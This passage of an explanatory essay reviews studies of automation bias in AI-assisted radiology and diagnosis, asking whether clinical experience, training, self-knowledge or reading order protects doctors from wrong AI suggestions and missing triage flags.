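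The best evidence for this view comes from a Munich study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025). Nine radiologists looked for aneurysms (bulges in an artery wall) on 20 brain MRI scans. Each radiologist read every scan twice, once with AI software and once without, at least four weeks apart. On ten of the scans, the software had marked something harmless, such as a loop in a blood vessel.

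The three beginners had at most a year of experience in neuroradiology. Without the software, they rated the falsely marked spots as certainly clear in 19 of 30 readings. With it, they did so in 7, and they recommended a follow-up MRI 21 times instead of 9. Three moderately experienced radiologists gave 18 clear ratings without the software and 14 with it. Three very experienced neuroradiologists gave 19 both times, even though they had been told to look at the AI's marks before the original images.

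With only three people in each group, one unusually stubborn expert could account for much of this. The beginners also had good reason to trust the software, which raised their sensitivity from 69% to 100%, while the experts already had a sensitivity of 94% without it.

Clinicians may learn to resist wrong AI estimates without decades of experience. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation study from 2026, gave radiology residents misleading estimates of breast cancer risk. In patients who had cancer, the wrong estimates nearly halved the accuracy of early-stage residents. Residents who had completed a dedicated breast imaging rotation did about as well with wrong estimates as with right ones.

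This is the most encouraging result for patients ranked low, because a misleading estimate for a patient with cancer is presumably falsely reassuring. But the residents were judging how suspicious a case looked, whereas a radiologist reading an unflagged scan has to search for abnormalities that nobody has pointed out.

### Wrong suggestions on 12 mammograms

The best-known experiment on experience and automation bias is less encouraging. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. A supposed AI system suggested a category for each one. Its first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust it, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

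| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced radiologists averaged more than 15 years in practice, according to Inside Precision Medicine. When the suggestion was wrong, they chose the correct category for five or six of 12 mammograms, while the beginners did so for two or three. Accuracy was 37 percentage points lower with wrong suggestions than with right ones for the most experienced radiologists and 60 points lower for the least experienced, so the drop was roughly two-fifths smaller in the most experienced group.

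These percentages probably exaggerate the harm from wrong suggestions. The experiment compared wrong suggestions with right ones, not with unaided reading, so some of the gap is help from the right suggestions. Choosing the wrong BI-RADS category also isn't the same as missing a cancer, since neighboring categories can be hard to tell apart. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* adds that the AI system was simulated, so the experiment measured how radiologists respond to advice they believe comes from AI, not how they work with a real product.

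Experience most clearly protected clinicians when the suggested category was too high. On the researchers' scale of bias toward such suggestions, beginners averaged 4.0, the middle group 2.4 and the most experienced 1.2. The Munich study also tested false alarms, so both experiments support the same limited claim that experts are better at dismissing them.

Specialists can apparently be too ready to accept a reassuring result. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024), breast radiologists read a set of mammograms, half of them from women with cancer. They first read without AI and then, after a six-week break, with a commercial system that rated each examination positive or negative and marked suspicious areas. With AI, their specificity rose from 67% to 85%, but sensitivity fell from 84% to 78%.

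A positive or negative result for a whole examination is fairly similar to a worklist flag, so the loss of sensitivity is worrying. But the AI session always came second, and the radiologists may have become stricter for reasons other than the AI. Many departments would accept a small loss of sensitivity for such a large gain in specificity, though perhaps not when the missed finding is a cancer.

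### Years in practice, skill and self-knowledge

Larger studies find that years of experience poorly predict who benefits from AI. Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, analyzed 140 radiologists who estimated the probability of 15 findings on chest X-rays, with and without AI predictions. AI's effect on average error varied widely among radiologists, from a reduction of 1.4 points to an increase of 1.3 points on a scale of 0 to 100. Years of experience did not reliably predict who would benefit, nor did specialization in chest imaging or familiarity with AI tools. The accuracy of the AI's prediction mattered more, and wrong predictions made the radiologists' estimates worse.

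Yu's team measured the net benefit of the AI, while the smaller experiments by Dratsch and Kim looked separately at cases where the AI was wrong, so the results don't quite contradict each other. An experienced clinician who rejects more of the AI's mistakes may also reject more of its good advice, and the two effects could cancel out.

Other studies find that less experienced readers gain more. In *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists*, from Singapore, AI raised the sensitivity of junior residents by 4.7 percentage points and of senior residents by 8.7. Consultants' 2-point gain was not statistically significant, but its confidence interval extended to 6.4 points, so their true gain could be as large as the junior residents'. The systematic review *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer* also found several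 studies in which less experienced readers benefited more, though many had only one reader in an experience group.

Skill is a different measure from years of experience, and it is easy to test badly. A radiologist who scores badly by chance without AI will look unskilled, and will then seem to improve a lot in the next session with AI. If researchers use the same cases to measure both skill and improvement, weak readers will seem to gain from AI even if it does nothing. Yu and colleagues found a strong link between low skill and gain when they used the same cases for both, and no significant link when they used separate ones.

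In *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, Martin (2026) reanalyzed the full dataset of 227 radiologists and kept the cases separate. He added a measure of self-knowledge, defined as the gap between a radiologist's average confidence and actual accuracy. A radiologist who is 95% confident on average and right 90% of the time has a gap of five points. Radiologists with smaller gaps gained more from AI than others who were equally accurate, and less accurate radiologists gained more than more accurate ones with similar gaps.

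These gains were small. Average accuracy rose from 90.1% to 90.6% with AI, and a difference of one standard deviation in self-knowledge was associated with another half a percentage point. This link lost statistical significance when Martin used a more detailed measure of how well confidence matched accuracy. The idea is still plausible, because deciding whether to overrule the software requires some sense of how often one is wrong, and long experience doesn't guarantee that.

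In the same experiment, Agarwal and colleagues found that AI predictions didn't improve radiologists' performance on average because the radiologists gave them too little weight, as *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) explains. This complicates the usual concern about automation bias, that clinicians rely on the machine too much. But the radiologists still moved toward the AI's prediction, so a wrong prediction still misled them.

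Radiologists may be more skeptical of software than of each other. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (2026) examined mammograms that a second reader checked after a first reading by either AI or a person. When the first reading was wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if AI had done that reading. But the AI had lower specificity than the human first readers, so its errors may have included more false alarms, which could be easier to correct.

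Human readers also defer to more senior colleagues. In British breast screening, second readers agreed with the first reader more often when the first was more experienced than they were, according to *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening*. If radiologists treat software the same way, they will defer to it more when it seems more skilled than they are. As the software improves, experts might then begin to defer to it as beginners do now.

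### Training doctors to doubt the machine

Experiments with language models test whether knowing about AI errors protects doctors from them. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial from the summer of 2025. The 44 doctors, all in Pakistan, had completed 20 hours of AI training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half the doctors, the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations.

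Doctors who received the flawed recommendations scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The advice was wrong in only half the cases, so if scores on the other half were unaffected, they fell by about 28 points where it was wrong. Doctors could choose whether to consult the AI, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician.

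The trial had no untrained group, so the training may have prevented a larger loss. But it clearly didn't protect the doctors from bad advice.

Researchers who left the AI's answers unaltered have found less harm. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (2026), doctors rarely switched from a right answer to a wrong one after seeing the AI's suggestions. Their top three diagnoses included the correct one in 57.5% of cases with AI and 37.2% without it. However, the cases were hard, so the doctors had few right answers to change. Specialists reading head CTs are right far more often, so wrong advice could lead them to change more right answers.

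### What happened in a working queue

*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) provides the closest evidence to an actual worklist. It covers 117,063 scans for suspected lung embolism, from before and after a large academic health system introduced AI. The software moved flagged scans to the top of the queue with a bright orange alert, and left unflagged scans in place with a grey marker.

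Radiologists more than 20 years out of medical school agreed with 80.6% of the flags, and those 6 to 10 years out agreed with 87.2%, but the differences between experience groups were not statistically significant. No one independently checked who was right, so the more experienced group's extra rejections could have been due to good judgment, stubbornness or chance.

Radiologists rejected almost 30% of flags in the first year and about 12% by the second. They may have learned that the flags were usually right, or they may have stopped checking them as carefully. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues also suggest that fear of liability could play a part. Two radiologists in the Munich study said they would feel obliged to follow up an AI finding for legal reasons even if they doubted it. Expertise offers little protection when a radiologist recognizes that a finding is wrong but follows it up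 anyway.

Radiologists agreed with 97% of the software's negative results. About nine in ten of these scans showed no embolism, so a radiologist who never looked at the marker would also have agreed with most of the negative results, although Goldsmith-Pinkham's team concludes that radiologists accept negative results more readily than positive ones. Radiologists reported an embolism despite a negative AI result in 1.6% of all scans, or about 15% of all the emboli they reported, so they were still finding clots without the software's help. Nobody knows how many emboli both the radiologists and the software missed.

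This is also a weak test of queue position. In more than 99% of cases, the typical radiologist had already opened the scan when the alert arrived, so the software mostly served as a second opinion.

### A verdict and a place in line

Most of these experiments gave clinicians something explicit to agree with, such as a BI-RADS category, a mark on an artery or a named diagnosis. A worklist position provides much less information. A scan may be low on the list just because it arrived late, and a flag without a marked location gives the radiologist no specific finding to accept. A false flag should therefore mislead experts less often than an explicit wrong finding. In the Alabama hemorrhage study, where flags appeared in pop-ups, specificity fell by only half a percentage point, a far smaller effect than in the mammography experiment.

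A missing flag may be more dangerous, partly because radiologists get little practice at catching the software's misses. In the earlier example of 1,000 head CTs, the software raised 95 false alarms and missed five hemorrhages. Radiologists discover a false alarm when they open the scan, so they often see this kind of error. Misses are rare, and a radiologist who also overlooks the hemorrhage learns nothing from it unless someone reports back later. With experience, radiologists are therefore likely to doubt the software's flags long before they doubt the absence of one.

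The Munich radiologists' comments fit this. Many trusted that a commercial product was designed for high sensitivity and were not very concerned about aneurysms it might miss. The study showed only that the most experienced among them could resist false marks.

Correcting a miss also takes more effort than rejecting a false mark, because the radiologist has to search the whole scan for an unmarked hemorrhage instead of checking one spot. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI suggestions in a labeling task. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort. The participants weren't clinicians, but a radiologist with 60 scans waiting has a similar incentive to skip the extra work.

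Clinicians may also take a missing output as reassurance, even when it only reflects the software's low confidence. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested software that withholds uncertain outputs. Withholding them reduced the harm from automation bias overall but increased false negatives.

Still, a radiologist who takes the missing flag into account isn't necessarily biased. Suppose a radiologist sees a faint spot on a head CT, and such a spot is ten times as likely in a patient with a hemorrhage as in one without. In the example, 5% of patients have a hemorrhage, so without any AI the spot would raise the probability to 34%. Bayes' rule then gives these results if the software catches 90% of hemorrhages and wrongly flags 10% of other scans:

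- If the software flagged the scan, the probability of a hemorrhage is 83%.
- If it did not, the probability is 5.5%.

The calculation is correct only if the software detects faint hemorrhages as reliably as obvious ones. If it misses half of the faint ones, the probability for the unflagged scan is about 23%, four times as high. Agarwal's team found that radiologists make this mistake by treating the AI's prediction as independent evidence, although both readings are based on the same image and the same features can cause errors in both.

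An expert could do better by knowing which hemorrhages the software tends to miss. This requires knowledge of the software as well as of hemorrhages, and a hospital could teach it by showing radiologists hemorrhages the software has missed.

### Reading first

A common proposal is to have clinicians reach their own conclusion before they see the AI's. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 70 US doctors and a customized version of GPT-4. Doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85% on written cases, and those who saw it after giving their own answer scored 82%. The difference was not significant, and allowing for years of experience didn't change the result. The doctors who saw the AI first did significantly better on the final diagnosis and next steps.

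The AI was usually right in this trial, so seeing its analysis early was mostly an advantage. Having doctors answer before they see the analysis is meant to help when the AI is wrong, which the trial wasn't designed to measure. Among doctors who answered first, scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after they saw the analysis and fell in 12, so doctors evidently can still abandon a good answer after committing to it.

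The trial also showed that the AI's second opinion was not very independent when the doctor went first. The AI had access to the doctor's answer, and its own list of diagnoses included all three of the doctor's initial suggestions in 48% of the cases checked, compared with only 3% when the AI went first. Triage software avoids this problem because it analyzes the scan before any radiologist has an opinion.

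Other evidence on the order in which clinicians and AI should assess a case is mixed. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* cites a meta-analysis of 52 studies in which clinicians did better when they considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when they and the AI worked in sequence.

Reminding doctors to check may help more than changing the order. *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis* (Liu and Wu, 2026) reports an experiment in which 96 doctors in China diagnosed ten written cases, then saw advice from GPT-5.2 and could change their answers. Doctors who received a prompt about their responsibility whenever they disagreed with the AI were right in 71.7% of cases, compared with 59.2% in the control group. Telling doctors that they bore full responsibility made no difference (59.6%). Aidoc's filing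 makes clinicians responsible for viewing the full images, but this result suggests that assigning responsibility doesn't by itself improve accuracy.

Each group had only 24 doctors. The prompt also can't help when the doctor and the software have both missed the same hemorrhage, because it appears only when they disagree.

On a sorted worklist, radiologists also have difficulty reading a scan before learning how the software ranked it, because they see its position before opening it. A department could move flagged scans up without marking them and reveal the flag only after the radiologist has drafted a report. It could also place a few unflagged scans among them, so that a high position no longer implies a finding. A maximum-wait rule already does some of this by moving unflagged scans to the front after a long wait. Mixing in more unflagged scans would make flagged patients wait slightly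 longer. Hospitals could test whether radiologists then find more of what the software missed, and whether the most experienced ones benefit at all.
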